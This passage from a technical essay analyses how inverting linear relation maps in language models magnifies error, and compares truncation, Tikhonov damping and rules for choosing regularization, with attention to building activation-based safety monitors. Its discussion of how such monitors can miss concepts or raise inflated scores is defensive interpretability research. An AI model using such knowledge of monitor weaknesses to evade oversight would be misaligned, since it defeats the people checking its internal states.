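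The prompt in step 2 must be one that was not used to estimate the map, because the map fits its own training prompts too well. In the extreme case, the map is estimated from a single prompt, with subject activation s₁ and object activation o₁. Its constant is b = o₁ − Ws₁, so o₁ cancels and o₁ − b is exactly Ws₁. The inverse then returns s₁, or the part of s₁ that a rank-k inverse keeps, so the plot would look reassuring but contain no information about the object.

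This cancellation may help explain a result that puzzled Chanin and colleagues. They estimated maps from one prompt each and derived a direction for, say, France. Accuracy was 0.69 when the prompt had a different country as its object, but only 0.31 when the object was France. They suspected that different objects have a regularizing effect. The derivation above, which is not in their paper, suggests a simpler explanation. Many objects in their data had only one training prompt, so the "inverted" direction for France was often just the filtered activation of one French city. This explanation is incomplete, because averaged subject activations also ignore the object's activation, yet they scored 0.70 in the main comparison. The filtering may account for some of the lost accuracy, since each one-prompt map keeps a different set of 192 directions.

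### Where the error comes from

Melnyk and Neumayer call measurements noisy if they only approximately equal the output of the forward mapping. In this sense the data for a relation map are always noisy, even though running the same prompt twice gives the same activation, apart from rounding. The mismatch between the data and the map's output has several causes, and more data would reduce only some of them.

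The small number of prompts leaves sampling error in both W and b. Chanin and colleagues report that performance varies with the training samples. Across their five random splits, the standard deviation of accuracy on Llama 2 7B was only 0.01, but that accuracy is an average over all relations, which can hide large variation in a single relation. Hernandez and colleagues found that scores level off after about five examples, but this does not show that five are enough for inversion. Faithfulness uses the map forwards, where weak directions have little effect, and the causality score can be high even when the edits are rough.

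The error from the model's nonlinearity is different because using more prompts doesn't reduce it. Even if the nonlinear remainder averages to zero over all cities, the remainders for French cities could all point the same way. Averaging over Paris, Lyon and Marseille would then not remove the error.

Layer normalization mainly affects the size of changes, but scaling the direction to unit length only partly removes the problem. As the previous section showed, the recovered vector is the sum of a part that depends on the object and a part that is the same for every object. If the averaged Jacobian is too small by a factor of three in every direction, the inverse makes the object-specific part three times too long. The common part keeps its length because it contains both the Jacobian and its inverse, so the factor cancels. The sum therefore changes direction. For a monitor, this change may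 even be welcome, since it gives more weight to France and less to cities in general. This too is a derivation, and the factor can't be assumed to be uniform. For athletes and their sports, the factor that Hernandez and colleagues measured had a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

Object activations also vary between prompts. The activation from which the model predicts "France" can depend on the city and the wording of the prompt. If these variations are independent, averaging over m prompts reduces them by a factor of √m. In the two-dimensional example, averaging 25 outputs would typically reduce the error in the weak direction from 0.02 to 0.004, and the recovered vector would be about 10 degrees off instead of 39. Averaging before or after the inversion gives the same result because the inverse is linear. Averaging doesn't help when an object has only one training prompt.

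Low numerical precision adds rounding error. Chanin and colleagues computed in 16 bits. Rounding a number to 16 bits changes it by up to 0.05 percent in the float16 format and 0.4 percent in bfloat16. In the worst case, rounding the output alone can produce a relative error of 100 percent when the condition number is about 2,000 in float16 or 250 in bfloat16. Higher precision reduces rounding error but not error from other sources.

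Averaging the objects therefore reduces only independent error. An error in b shifts the recovered vector by the same amount for every prompt and every object, so an average over a thousand French cities would still contain the full shift. An error in W also affects every prompt, but its effect is harder to describe.

### Error in the map itself

Suppose the estimated matrix is W + E, where E is the error. To first order in E, its inverse is

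(W + E)⁻¹ ≈ W⁻¹ − W⁻¹EW⁻¹.

Tran and Vishnoi (2025) start from this classical result in *Perturbation Bounds for Low-Rank Inverse Approximations under Noise*. Applying it to the error-free output Ws shows that an error E in the matrix changes the recovered vector by −W⁻¹Es. The matrix error therefore acts like an output error of −Es, and the inverse magnifies it in the same way.

Suppose the lower left entry of W in the worked example is 0.01 instead of 0, an error of half a percent of the largest singular value. Even with a perfect output of (2, 0.004), the inverse now returns (1, −0.3), which is 28 degrees from the correct direction. The wrong entry adds a small part of the input's strong component to the output's weak component, and the inverse multiplies that addition by 50.

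The classical bound on the change in the inverse is

‖(W + E)⁻¹ − W⁻¹‖ ≤ (‖E‖/σₙ²) / (1 − ‖E‖/σₙ),

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. The smallest singular value of W appears squared, and the bound holds only if ‖E‖ is smaller than σₙ. Beyond that point, W + E may have no inverse at all.

For relation maps there is some relief, because the errors in W and b are related. The following step is again derived here. If one calculates b from the same Jacobians, as the method does, an error E in W changes b by roughly −Es̄, where s̄ is the average subject's activation. The two errors partly cancel, and what remains in the recovered vector is about

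−(W + E)⁻¹E(s − s̄).

The large part that all cities share has dropped out. But s − s̄ is what distinguishes French cities from others, so inversion magnifies the error as badly as before, relative to the part of the vector that matters for the concept.

An inverse that keeps only the k largest singular values avoids dividing by the smallest ones, but it has to pick out the right k directions from a matrix with errors in it. Two theorems describe how reliable the choice is. Weyl's inequality states that no singular value moves by more than ‖E‖. A measured singular value smaller than ‖E‖ could therefore be pure error, with a true value of zero. Wedin's theorem concerns the directions. In the form that Ostrow and colleagues use, it compares the space spanned by the k strongest input directions of W with the corresponding space for W + E. The largest angle θ between the two spaces satisfies

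sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (gap − ‖E‖), where gap = σₖ − σₖ₊₁,

provided the gap exceeds ‖E‖. With a gap eleven times the error, the space turns by less than 6 degrees. With a gap only twice the error, the right-hand side is 1 and the theorem no longer excludes a right angle. Gaps among the first k singular values do not matter, since directions that mix within the space leave the space unchanged.

Small errors can change a low-rank inverse completely when the gap between singular values is small. Suppose W is a diagonal matrix with entries 101 and 100, and errors of 1 and 3 change these to 102 and 103. No entry of the full inverse changes by more than 3 percent, but an inverse that keeps only the largest singular value switches from the first coordinate to the second, a turn of 90 degrees. The numbers come from a construction by Tran and Vishnoi, who use it to show that the error of a low-rank inverse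 can exceed that of the full inverse by an arbitrarily large factor. Their bounds do not apply to relation maps, because they treat symmetric matrices and keep the smallest eigenvalues instead of the largest singular values, but both settings need a gap. In one of their test cases, a matrix of 1,083 rows from structural engineering, the gaps at ranks 2 and 7 were below a billionth, and they left out both ranks as numerically unstable.

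A smoothly falling spectrum has small gaps everywhere. In the invented spectrum σᵢ = 1/i, the gap after the 192nd singular value is 0.0027 percent of the largest singular value. Wedin's theorem would give a useful guarantee only if the error in W were less than half that gap, which is unlikely with 20 prompts. Even without that guarantee, directions far stronger than the cut remain in the retained space as long as the error is small compared with the difference between their singular values and the discarded ones. The error mostly mixes directions close to the cut, so how far the recovered vector turns depends on how much of it lies along those directions.

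### What is known about the spectra of relation maps

How much inversion magnifies error depends on the singular values of actual relation maps, and published measurements are hard to find. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the failure of the full inverse to noisy small singular values, but their evidence is a plot of performance against rank, not the spectrum. Chanin and colleagues also plot performance against rank. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* reports no spectrum either, but it does compress 47 relation maps together. The maps would have 788 million parameters if stored separately, yet a compressed version with fewer than a million beat the uncompressed Jacobian maps on the paper's accuracy-based version of faithfulness. Predicting objects may therefore require only a few directions. But the compressed maps were trained under a size constraint,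 so we can't use them to infer the small singular values of an averaged Jacobian.

The closest measurements are of Jacobians not tied to a particular relation. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open models, from an activation in the middle of the model to the last layer at the next token, using texts that included news, poems, recipes and computer code. They plotted the 100 largest singular values with fitted power laws, which would mean a gradual decline. They left out the rest as possibly noisy, even though they had computed with 32-bit weights, so the plot omits the smallest singular values, which magnify error most in a full inverse. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports spectra of extremely low rank for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Each matrix describes the model's computation on one input, a sentence about a bridge near San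 Francisco.

Neither result transfers directly, because averaging can change a spectrum completely. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) each have a condition number of 100, but their average has two equal singular values, so its condition number is 1. Ostrow and colleagues prove a general version, in which many matrices with the same steeply falling spectrum average to a flat one. Averaging can also raise the condition number. The diagonal matrices with entries (1, 1) and (1, −0.98) are both easy to invert, but their average has a condition number of 100. A low condition number would not show that a relation map is accurate, since the average in the first example is safe to invert but resembles neither original matrix.

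GPT-J's architecture gives some reason to expect W to have many weak directions. Only attention moves information from the subject's position to the position where the model produces the object. Each layer's 16 attention heads split the 4,096 dimensions between them, so each head can pass on 256 numbers from a given position. If only a few heads attend to the subject when the model retrieves a fact, W will transmit a few hundred directions strongly and the rest weakly. This is an inference from the model's design, not a measurement.

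This explanation does agree with the plots of performance against rank. For the directions that Chanin and colleagues derived from Llama 2 7B, accuracy and causality peaked at about rank 200. On GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found that causality rose up to about rank 256 and then declined, while faithfulness stayed level. The singular values beyond that rank evidently add little to the forward map but harm its inverse. Tran and Vishnoi construct an extreme case, a matrix with one large eigenvalue and many tiny ones, where the error doubles all the tiny ones. This leaves the best rank-one approximation of the matrix unchanged but halves the largest eigenvalue of the inverse. A test of the forward map would be very unlikely to detect such an error.

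## Regularization: truncating, damping and choosing how much

The plain inverse divides each component of the data by its singular value, however small that value is. A regularized inverse does the same and then multiplies each component of the answer by a filter factor fᵢ between 0 and 1. Writing y for o − b, the object's activation minus the map's constant, the answer is

x = the sum of fᵢ (uᵢ · y / σᵢ) vᵢ over all i.

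If every factor is 1, the result is the plain inverse. A factor near 0 suppresses a component that may be mostly magnified error, but it also suppresses any part of the true answer in that component.

### Truncation and damping

Truncation sets fᵢ to 1 for the k largest singular values and to 0 for the rest. This gives the rank-k inverse that both Hernandez and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues used. Tikhonov damping, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, instead uses

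fᵢ = σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + α²),

where the user chooses α. A component whose singular value is ten times α keeps 99 percent of its size, one whose singular value equals α keeps half, and one whose singular value is a tenth of α keeps 1 percent. (Notation varies. Melnyk and Neumayer write α for what is α² here.)

Damping doesn't require a singular value decomposition. The damped answer is the x that minimizes

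‖Wx − y‖² + α²‖x‖²,

and it equals (WᵀW + α²I)⁻¹Wᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression uses the same kind of penalty when it estimates W from data. Here W is already fixed, and the penalty applies to the length of the answer.

Both methods limit how far the inverse can magnify an output error. The limit is 1/σₖ for truncation and 1/(2α) for damping, whose multiplier σ/(σ² + α²) is largest when σ = α. Both methods also introduce a systematic error. Melnyk and Neumayer bound the total error by the sum of a data error, which comes from measurement error, and an approximation error, which would remain even if the measurement were perfect. More regularization reduces the data error but increases the approximation error.

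Damping copes better with errors in the matrix. In the earlier example with singular values of 101 and 100, a small error swapped their order and turned the rank-one inverse by 90 degrees. Damping gives two nearly equal singular values nearly equal factors, so swapping them hardly matters. The following bound makes this general; it is a derivation, not a published result. Let R be the damped inverse of W, and R′ that of W + E. Then

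R′ − R = −R′ER + α²(W′ᵀW′ + α²I)⁻¹Eᵀ(WWᵀ + α²I)⁻¹, with W′ = W + E.

The first term is at most ‖E‖/(4α²) and the second at most ‖E‖/α², so the inverse changes by at most 1.25‖E‖/α². Unlike Wedin's theorem, this bound does not require a gap between singular values. It has α where the classical bound for the plain inverse has the smallest singular value.

Adding αI to a matrix does not always suppress the weak directions. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes a method for steering a model, which means changing its activations to change its output. The method solves (Σ + αI)v = β for v, where Σ is a covariance matrix and β is a concept direction. This multiplies the component of β along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ by 1/(λ + α), which is largest for the weakest directions. This weighting suits a procedure that takes many small steps and recomputes Σ after each one,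 because a step along a weak direction can lead to a region where Σ is more informative, whereas an inverted direction is computed once, with no later step to correct it.

### The beliefs behind the factors

Choosing filter factors amounts to assuming something about the answer before seeing the data. Suppose the components of the answer are independent and normally distributed around zero, with the same typical size s in every direction. Suppose the output errors are also normally distributed, with typical size ε in every direction. The most probable answer is then the damped one with α = ε/s. Truncation corresponds to a more extreme assumption, that the first k components could have any size and the others are exactly zero.

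Neither belief describes activations well, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the component along vᵢ has its own typical size sᵢ, the factor with the smallest expected squared error is

fᵢ = σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + ε²/sᵢ²).

Estimating each sᵢ from ordinary activations requires no dangerous examples, but it would be risky for a safety monitor. A dangerous state might differ from ordinary ones in directions where ordinary activations hardly vary, and the resulting factors would suppress those directions most.

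Regularization also doesn't have to assume that the answer is centred on zero. Raviola and Peherstorfer (2026), in *Dirac-Frenkel dynamics with inertia for nonlinearly parametrized solutions of evolution problems*, study neural networks whose weights change over time to follow a physical equation. At each moment, they must invert a Jacobian to find the weights' velocity. They note that truncation and damping both push poorly determined components of this velocity towards zero, truncation more abruptly. Their alternative pulls the velocity towards its previous value, so poorly determined components keep their earlier motion.

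For a relation map, the natural equivalent would be to pull the answer towards the average subject activation s̄. This too is a derivation. Minimizing ‖Wx − y‖² + α²‖x − s̄‖² gives

x = s̄ + R(y − Ws̄).

If the Jacobians for different subjects are similar, y − Ws̄ is roughly the object's activation minus the average object activation. The answer is then the average city activation plus a damped estimate of what distinguishes French cities. A monitor for "located in France" should use only the damped estimate, which leaves out most of what the directions for different countries share.

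### A stable answer can be wrong

The two-dimensional example from the previous section has singular values 2 and 0.02, a true vector of (1, 0.2) and an output error of (0.01, 0.02). The plain inverse returns a vector 39 degrees from the true one. Rank-1 truncation returns (1.005, 0), which is 11 degrees off. Damping with α = 0.05 multiplies the plain inverse's two components by 0.999 and 0.138 and returns (1.004, 0.166), which is 2 degrees off.

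Now suppose the concept lies mostly in the weak direction, so the true vector is (0.2, 1). The correct output is (0.4, 0.02), and the same error changes it to (0.41, 0.04). The plain inverse returns (0.205, 2). Its second component is twice the true value, but the direction is only 5 degrees off. Damping returns (0.205, 0.276), which is 25 degrees off, and truncation returns (0.205, 0), which is 79 degrees off.

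Some of these angles depend on luck. The table adds what happens if the error in the weak direction is −0.02 instead of 0.02.

| | True vector (1, 0.2), error +0.02 | True vector (1, 0.2), error −0.02 | True vector (0.2, 1), error +0.02 | True vector (0.2, 1), error −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inverse | 39° | 50° | 5° | 79° |
| Damping, α = 0.05 | 2° | 18° | 25° | 79° |
| Rank-1 truncation | 11° | 11° | 79° | 79° |

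Damping does well in the first column because two errors nearly cancel. Damping removes 0.172 from the true weak component of 0.2, and the damped output error adds 0.138 back. When the output error has the opposite sign, the two errors add. In the last column, the output error exactly cancels the concept's weak output, and no method can restore it.

Truncation gives the same direction in all four columns, but that direction is 79 degrees off in two of them. Someone who checked only whether the direction changed with the data would wrongly conclude that it was completely reliable.

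The best factor also depends on the concept, so two concepts that share a relation map can need different amounts of regularization. With ε = 0.02, the formula above gives an ideal weak factor of 0.04 if the true weak component has size 0.2, and 0.5 if it has size 1. Damping with α = 0.05 uses 0.138 for both.

Damping also reduces the effect of an error in W, but by less. With the wrong matrix entry of 0.01 from the previous section, the plain inverse is 28 degrees off even when the output is perfect, and the damped inverse is 14 degrees off. The damped inverse would be 10 degrees off even with the correct matrix, so most of its error comes from damping itself.

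### Are the small singular values noise?

Experiments with relation maps have used truncation and tested different ranks. Hernandez and colleagues' edits on GPT-J worked best at a rank of about 256, and Chanin and colleagues' directions on Llama 2 7B worked best at about 200. Higher ranks, which add weaker directions, made both worse.

Hernandez and colleagues blame noise in the small singular values. This is plausible, but the rank experiments support only part of it.

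The extra directions included at high ranks make the concept direction itself worse. Chanin and colleagues scale every direction to unit length and measure accuracy without making an edit, yet accuracy still falls at high ranks. Edit length may also contribute to the failures in Hernandez and colleagues' experiments. They do not scale their edits to a standard length, and an inverse that divides by tiny singular values produces enormous edits, which might push the activation far outside its normal range.

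A small singular value can be accurate and still make the inverse less accurate if the output error is large enough. Adding the direction vᵢ to a truncated inverse reduces the expected squared error only if the true answer's component along vᵢ is larger than ε/σᵢ, the magnified output error. In the worked example, the matrix was exact and the weak direction still ruined the plain inverse. A peak near rank 200 shows roughly where the magnified error exceeds the useful part of the answer, averaged over many relations. It doesn't show whether the error came from W, b or the object's activation.

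Repeating the measurement with more prompts would help separate these causes. The best rank should rise with the number of prompts if the main problem is sampling error in W, but hardly change if it is the model's nonlinearity. Chanin and colleagues estimated the maps from five prompts when they varied the rank, but from 20 in their main comparison. The best rank for the main comparison may therefore have been higher than the 192 they used.

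Faithfulness stays level beyond rank 256, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because directions that W shrinks have little effect on the predicted word, however much of the concept they contain. When the true vector is (0.2, 1), the weak direction contains nearly all of the concept but contributes only a twentieth as much to the output as the strong one.

Some evidence connects large singular values with meaning. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* decodes the top three singular vectors of a Jacobian into words. For a prompt beginning "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words for Qwen 3 8B include "Bridge", "highway" and "Golden". But these are three directions out of thousands. To show that the directions with small singular values are noise, one would have to examine the 300th or the 3,000th and find that they decode to nothing meaningful or change completely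 from prompt to prompt.

There is also no agreed number of directions that a relation needs. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fits maps from subjects to the output vectors of their answers, using a rank of 512, fixed in advance, for every relation in five models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. The evidence so far supports the conclusion that existing relation maps are too inaccurate for their weak directions to be inverted safely, but it does not show that those directions are meaningless.

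### A damped inverse tuned on known answers

The closest published test of tuned damping on language models is in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, August 2026). Zhang and McCoy propose that models store a sentence as a set of role-filler pairs. In "the carpenter will see the magician", "carpenter" fills the subject role and "magician" the object role. They give each role and each filler a vector, take the outer product of the two vectors in each pair, and sum the results. They then use a learned matrix and a constant to turn this sum into an approximation of the model's activation.

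To identify the subject from an activation, they have to invert the matrix. In their small recurrent networks, this means recovering 4,096 numbers from 256. They also tried a square matrix, with 400 numbers on each side, and found many singular values close to zero. The plain inverse recovered the role-filler table from the matrix's own output but failed on the network's real activations, even though these were closely correlated with that output. This is the clearest published example of a small mismatch causing an inverse to fail.

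Zhang and McCoy therefore used Tikhonov damping, and report that the right amount was crucial. They took a batch of 128 activations with known roles and fillers, and searched for the λ (α² in the notation used here) that minimized the squared difference between the recovered and correct tables. The search starts with a range from 10⁻¹² to 10¹². Each step compares the errors at two values that split the range into thirds on a logarithmic scale, then discards the outer third next to the worse value. After about 16 steps, the ends of the range differ by about 10 percent. This finds the best value if the error has a single minimum.

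The resulting inverse provided linear classifiers that needed no further training. On EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns a sentence into one vector, these classifiers identified the subject, verb and object at least 99.8 percent of the time, about as often as trained probes. On ModernBERT, a similar model, they identified the subject 90 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a trained probe.

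These results show that a damped inverse can produce good directions under favourable conditions. The sentences all had the same form, with 77 possible nouns and five verbs, and the training set contained more than 23,000 of them. A safety team might have only 20 prompts and a vague concept.

Tuning on known answers carries over to relation maps. In most inverse problems the true answer is unknown, but here the model computes both the subject's activation s and the object's activation o. One could set aside some prompts, recover s from o with different values of α, and keep the value whose result is closest to the true s. Subtracting the average subject from s first would keep features shared by all cities from dominating the comparison. Averaging over several French cities would also help, because much of what distinguishes Paris from an average city has nothing to do with France. This method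 is a proposal, whereas published work on relation maps has used rank searches. The proposal's weakness is that the best α for countries may not be the best α for a dangerous concept.

### Choosing the strength without known answers

Inverse-problem theory offers other rules. They differ mainly in what they require the user to know.

The discrepancy principle requires the size of the output error, δ. It chooses the largest α for which

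‖Wx − y‖ ≤ τδ,

where τ is a constant slightly above 1. *Regula falsi based automatic regularization method for PDE constrained optimization* (2018) gives the reason: once the answer fits the data to within the error, fitting them more closely may only fit the error. Melnyk and Neumayer add that the rule needs a matrix whose outputs can come arbitrarily close to any measurement. If part of y lies outside what W can produce and is longer than τδ, no α satisfies the inequality.

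In the two-dimensional example, δ is 0.0224. With τ = 1.1, the rule gives α ≈ 0.12 for the true vector (1, 0.2), and the resulting direction is about 10 degrees off. For (0.2, 1), it gives α ≈ 0.025 and a direction about 4 degrees off. With α fixed at 0.05, the errors were 2 and 25 degrees, so the rule does worse on the first concept and much better on the second. It gives a smaller α for the second concept because the data has a large component along the weak direction, which is hard to attribute to error. If the output error cancels that component, the rule fails, as every other method does.

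The discrepancy principle is unusually attractive for relation maps because one can estimate δ by calculating the error o − Ws − b on prompts not used to estimate the map, whereas engineers who sharpen a blurred photograph usually have to guess it. There are two complications. First, the slope of W has to be corrected before measuring the error. For athletes and their sports, W underestimates changes by a factor of 2.5, so the uncorrected error would be at least 60 percent of the change itself, and the rule would damp away most of what distinguishes one sport from another. Second, δ is a single number, but the error may be much larger in some output directions than in others. Dividing each output direction by its typical error before inverting would deal with this, if there are enough prompts to estimate those errors.

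*Tikhonov functionals with a tolerance measure introduced in the regularization* (2020) reports that the rule also tends to select small values of α, which in a relation map would let more error through.

The L-curve is a way to choose α without knowing δ. One plots the length of the answer, ‖x‖, against the misfit, ‖Wx − y‖, for many values of α on logarithmic axes. When α is very small, the answer is long and changes rapidly with α, because magnified error dominates it. When α is large, the length changes little while the misfit grows. The curve often looks like an L, and one picks the α at the corner, usually defined as the point of greatest curvature. *The Image Deblurring Problem* (2022) shows this on a photograph. An α below the corner value smooths the picture too little, an α above it smooths the picture too much, and the corner value gives the best result.

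However, *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) warns that for some problems the curve has no L shape. In the two-dimensional example, the curve has no clear corner when the true vector is (1, 0.2). When the true vector is (0.2, 1), the curve has a distinct corner near α = 0.2, but the direction recovered there is 73 degrees off. Choosing the corner assumes that a long component in the weak direction is magnified error, which is usually sensible, but here the component was real. Two singular values are too few for a fair test of the L-curve, but the same mistake is possible with 4,096 if a concept lies mainly in weak directions.

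Generalized cross-validation also works without δ. Its idea is that a good answer, computed from part of the data, should predict the rest. For a relation map, this would mean leaving out one coordinate of the object's activation, recovering x from the others, and predicting the missing coordinate from Wx. A formula avoids repeating this thousands of times. One chooses the regularization that minimizes

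‖Wx − y‖² / (n − the sum of all fᵢ)²,

where n is the number of output coordinates. For truncation, the sum of the factors is just the rank k. It follows that raising the rank by one pays only if the square of the new coefficient uᵢ · y is more than about twice the average square of the coefficients still left out. In the plot for the discrete Picard condition, this is roughly the point where the coefficients stop falling and level off.

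The rule works well when the errors in different coordinates are independent and equally large, but errors in a relation map probably aren't. If the model's nonlinearity shifts many coordinates of "France" together, the remaining coordinates can help predict the error in the one left out. Cross-validation would then treat the shared error as signal and select too little regularization.

According to a theorem known as the Bakushinskii veto, if the inverse is discontinuous, no rule that chooses the amount of regularization from the data alone can guarantee that the answer converges to the truth as the error shrinks to zero. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) summarizes the theorem as a requirement that stable regularization methods use an estimate of the noise level. Melnyk and Neumayer note that rules without such an estimate often work in practice. The veto does not strictly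 apply to relation maps, because a finite matrix has a continuous pseudoinverse and the errors in a relation map do not shrink to zero. But the error can be measured on harmless prompts, so there is little reason to use a rule that ignores it.

### Tuning on accuracy or edit success

Published work on relation maps mostly chooses settings by trying several and keeping the ones that score best, instead of using these rules. This requires labelled examples but no theory of the error. It is a reasonable way to study how well a relation can be inverted, but it is less suitable for building a monitor.

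Some of the improvement may be luck. Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer and β for each relation, tuning on the same subjects they scored. Suppose each of 36 settings had a true success rate of 50 percent and was tested on eight countries. If the results were independent, there would be a 72 percent chance that at least one setting got seven or more right. Real settings share their test countries, so they tend to succeed and fail together, which lowers the figure. But with so few examples, the best score is still weak evidence of how good its setting is.

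More test data would remove the luck, but causality would still measure how well an edit works rather than how accurate the direction is. Faithfulness cannot be used to choose a rank for the inverse, since it hardly changes beyond rank 256. Merullo and colleagues treat a causality score above 0.9 as a sign that a relation is nearly perfectly linear. But causality depends on what the model does with an edit, and an error along a direction that W shrinks has little effect on the result unless the error is very large. A monitor takes a dot product with the concept direction, which does not shrink the error. In the worked example, the plain inverse's error of 1 in the weak direction changes the map's output by only 1 percent. But if a monitor scores the activation (0, 1), which has little to do with the concept (1, 0.2), the score is 0.20 with the correct unit direction and 0.77, almost four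 times as high, with the one from the plain inverse.

Tuning on edits can also choose too low a rank. If the concept is (0.2, 1), a monitor using the rank-1 direction scores the activation (1, 0) five times as high as the concept's own activation. An edit along that direction could still succeed, because the strong direction has most of the influence on the output.

Accuracy is more relevant to monitoring because it uses dot products. But it only compares directions with each other, so it doesn't detect a shared error that could push a monitor's score over a fixed threshold. It also doesn't penalize high scores on text that mentions no city, and most of a monitor's input would be such text.

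The two scores can also favour different settings. Chanin and colleagues found that causality was highest when they took the subject's activation from earlier layers, while accuracy kept rising up to layer 19. On average, both peaked near the same rank. Hernandez and colleagues found that the correlation between causality and faithfulness across relations was 0.84 when they tuned for causality and 0.74 when they tuned for faithfulness.

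A safety team would do better to compare ranks, or values of α, by how many target cases the monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. False alarms are easy to count because they require only ordinary text, but if the team has just three known target cases and tries dozens of settings on them, one setting could score best by luck. With so few examples, it makes more sense to set α from the measured output error on harmless prompts and keep the dangerous examples for checking the finished monitor.

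## What the inverse cannot determine

An inverse can fail because the answer is unstable, so that a small error in the data changes it a lot, or because the answer is not unique, so that many answers fit the data equally well. More precise data reduces instability but can't fix non-uniqueness, because the output doesn't contain the information needed to choose among those answers.

Truncation stabilizes the answer but leaves part of it undetermined. In the two-dimensional example with singular values 2 and 0.02, dropping the smaller one lets any value of the second component fit the remaining data. The inverse sets that component to zero by convention.

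Geophysicists, who often have too few measurements to determine what lies underground, keep the two problems apart with a formula. *Resolution analysis*, a set of lecture notes, writes the estimate as the sum of two terms. For a relation map with output error e, they are

W†(o − b) = W†Ws + W†e.

The first term is what the inverse would return from perfect data, and the second is the magnified error. The matrix W†W in the first term is called the resolution matrix. If it is the identity matrix, perfect data gives back s. Otherwise, as *Properties of Generalized Least Squares* explains, each recovered number is typically a weighted average of several true ones.

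For a rank-k inverse, the resolution matrix is P = V_kV_kᵀ, where the columns of V_k are the k input directions that W stretches most. Multiplying s by P projects it onto those directions, keeping the part of s that lies along them and removing the rest. The cosine of the angle between s and Ps is ‖Ps‖/‖s‖. At rank 192, an activation spread evenly across all 4,096 directions would keep about 22 percent of its length and turn by more than 77 degrees. Real activations may line up much better with the directions W stretches most, and anyone who has the map can check.

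### If the relation map were exact

Suppose that the relation map were perfect, so that o = Ws + b for every city. The following algebra is derived here and is not a published result. The inverse would return Ps for each French city, and averaging over French cities would give

v = P s̄_F, divided by its own length,

where s̄_F is the average activation of the French cities in the training prompts. The object's activation has dropped out. One could compute the same direction without ever looking at how the model represents "France" in its output.

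This is almost the same as the averaging baseline that Chanin and colleagues used, which is s̄_F without the projection P. With an exact map, the inverted direction's lead over that baseline would come entirely from P. They did not test projected averages, so how much of the lead the projection explains is unclear. It plausibly explains a good deal, because P keeps the directions with the most influence on the object and drops thousands of others, many of which may describe a city's size or spelling.

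With a real map, the object's activation does contribute something, but only through the mismatch between the map and the model. Let s̄ be the average activation over all cities, and suppose the model's output changes γ times as much between cities as W predicts. The inverse then returns

P(s̄ + γ(s̄_F − s̄)),

which exaggerates the difference between French cities and others, by a factor of 2.5 or more if the slope errors that Hernandez and colleagues measured are typical.

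The term P s̄ is the same for every country. If γ is 1, P s̄ has length 4, and the country-specific parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to P s̄ and to each other, the directions for France and China are about 20 degrees apart. The edits by Hernandez and colleagues avoid this shared term because they invert the difference between two objects.

This also matters for rare behaviour, because harmless examples can supply the projection P, but the part of the direction specific to the dangerous concept still has to come from a dangerous example. If there is only one such example, the direction will also contain anything else peculiar to it that P does not remove.

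### Maps built from a single prompt

The same algebra is relevant to the single-prompt experiment that puzzled Chanin and colleagues. Accuracy was 0.31 when the map's prompt had the same object as the concept and 0.69 when it had a different one. Causality was similarly lower with the same object, at 0.31 compared with 0.70.

The cancellation described earlier may explain part of this, and the algebra suggests what the rest could be, though nobody has tested the hypothesis. For a map estimated from one prompt, with subject activation s₁ and object activation o₁, inverting an object's activation o gives

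W†(o − b) = Ps₁ + W†(o − o₁).

If the same prompt supplies both the map and the object, only Ps₁ is left, with no contrast between France and anywhere else. Adding more prompts whose object is "France" would hardly help, because o − o₁ would mostly reflect differences in wording, which the inverse magnifies.

If the map comes from a Chinese city instead, o − o₁ is the difference between "France" and "China". An exact map would turn this into P(s − s₁), and the sum would be Ps, again without contrast. So an exact map cannot explain the gap. But if W underestimates the slope by a factor of γ, the sum is

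P(γs − (γ − 1)s₁).

With γ = 2.5, this is 2.5 times the French city minus 1.5 times the Chinese one. Underestimating the slope adds a contrast that the same-object maps lack.

Lack of contrast can't fully explain the poor results, because plain averages also lack contrast and did much better. The projection may explain the rest. Each country apparently had its own map and therefore its own P, so the projected part of a typical city's activation would differ in length between countries. The country with the longest projected part would then have an advantage for every test city.

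Suppose that China's map keeps a part of length 4 and France's a part of length 4.4, that the country-specific parts have length 1, and that all these parts are perpendicular. Without contrast, a Chinese city scores 4.12 for China and 4.29 for France, so France ranks first. If both maps come from a third country and γ is 2.5, the scores are 3.74 and 3.67, and China ranks first. I chose these numbers so that the two cases would give different results. Plain averages involve no projection, so they don't favor any country in this way.

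The hypothesis is easy to test. If it is right, the wrong answers in the same-object condition should be concentrated on a few countries. Computing Ps₁ directly, without the object's activation, should reproduce the accuracy of 0.31 wherever an object has only one training prompt. Subtracting the average city from each test activation before scoring should recover much of the lost accuracy, because it removes the head start. If the accuracy doesn't recover, the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete.

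Whatever the cause, a safety team with only one dangerous example should not also use it to estimate the map, because that is the condition that scored 0.31.

### Different vectors with similar steering effects

Non-uniqueness also affects the vectors researchers add to activations to steer a model. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that the right vector can never be identified from the model's behaviour. Let J be the Jacobian from a layer's activation to the model's output scores for every possible next token. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero n, then adding v + n has the same effect as adding v, to first order. The same holds for any multiple of n, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

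The argument is correct if J has a null space. But J has one row per vocabulary token, and far more rows than columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee a null space. Whether J has a large null space in real models is an empirical question.

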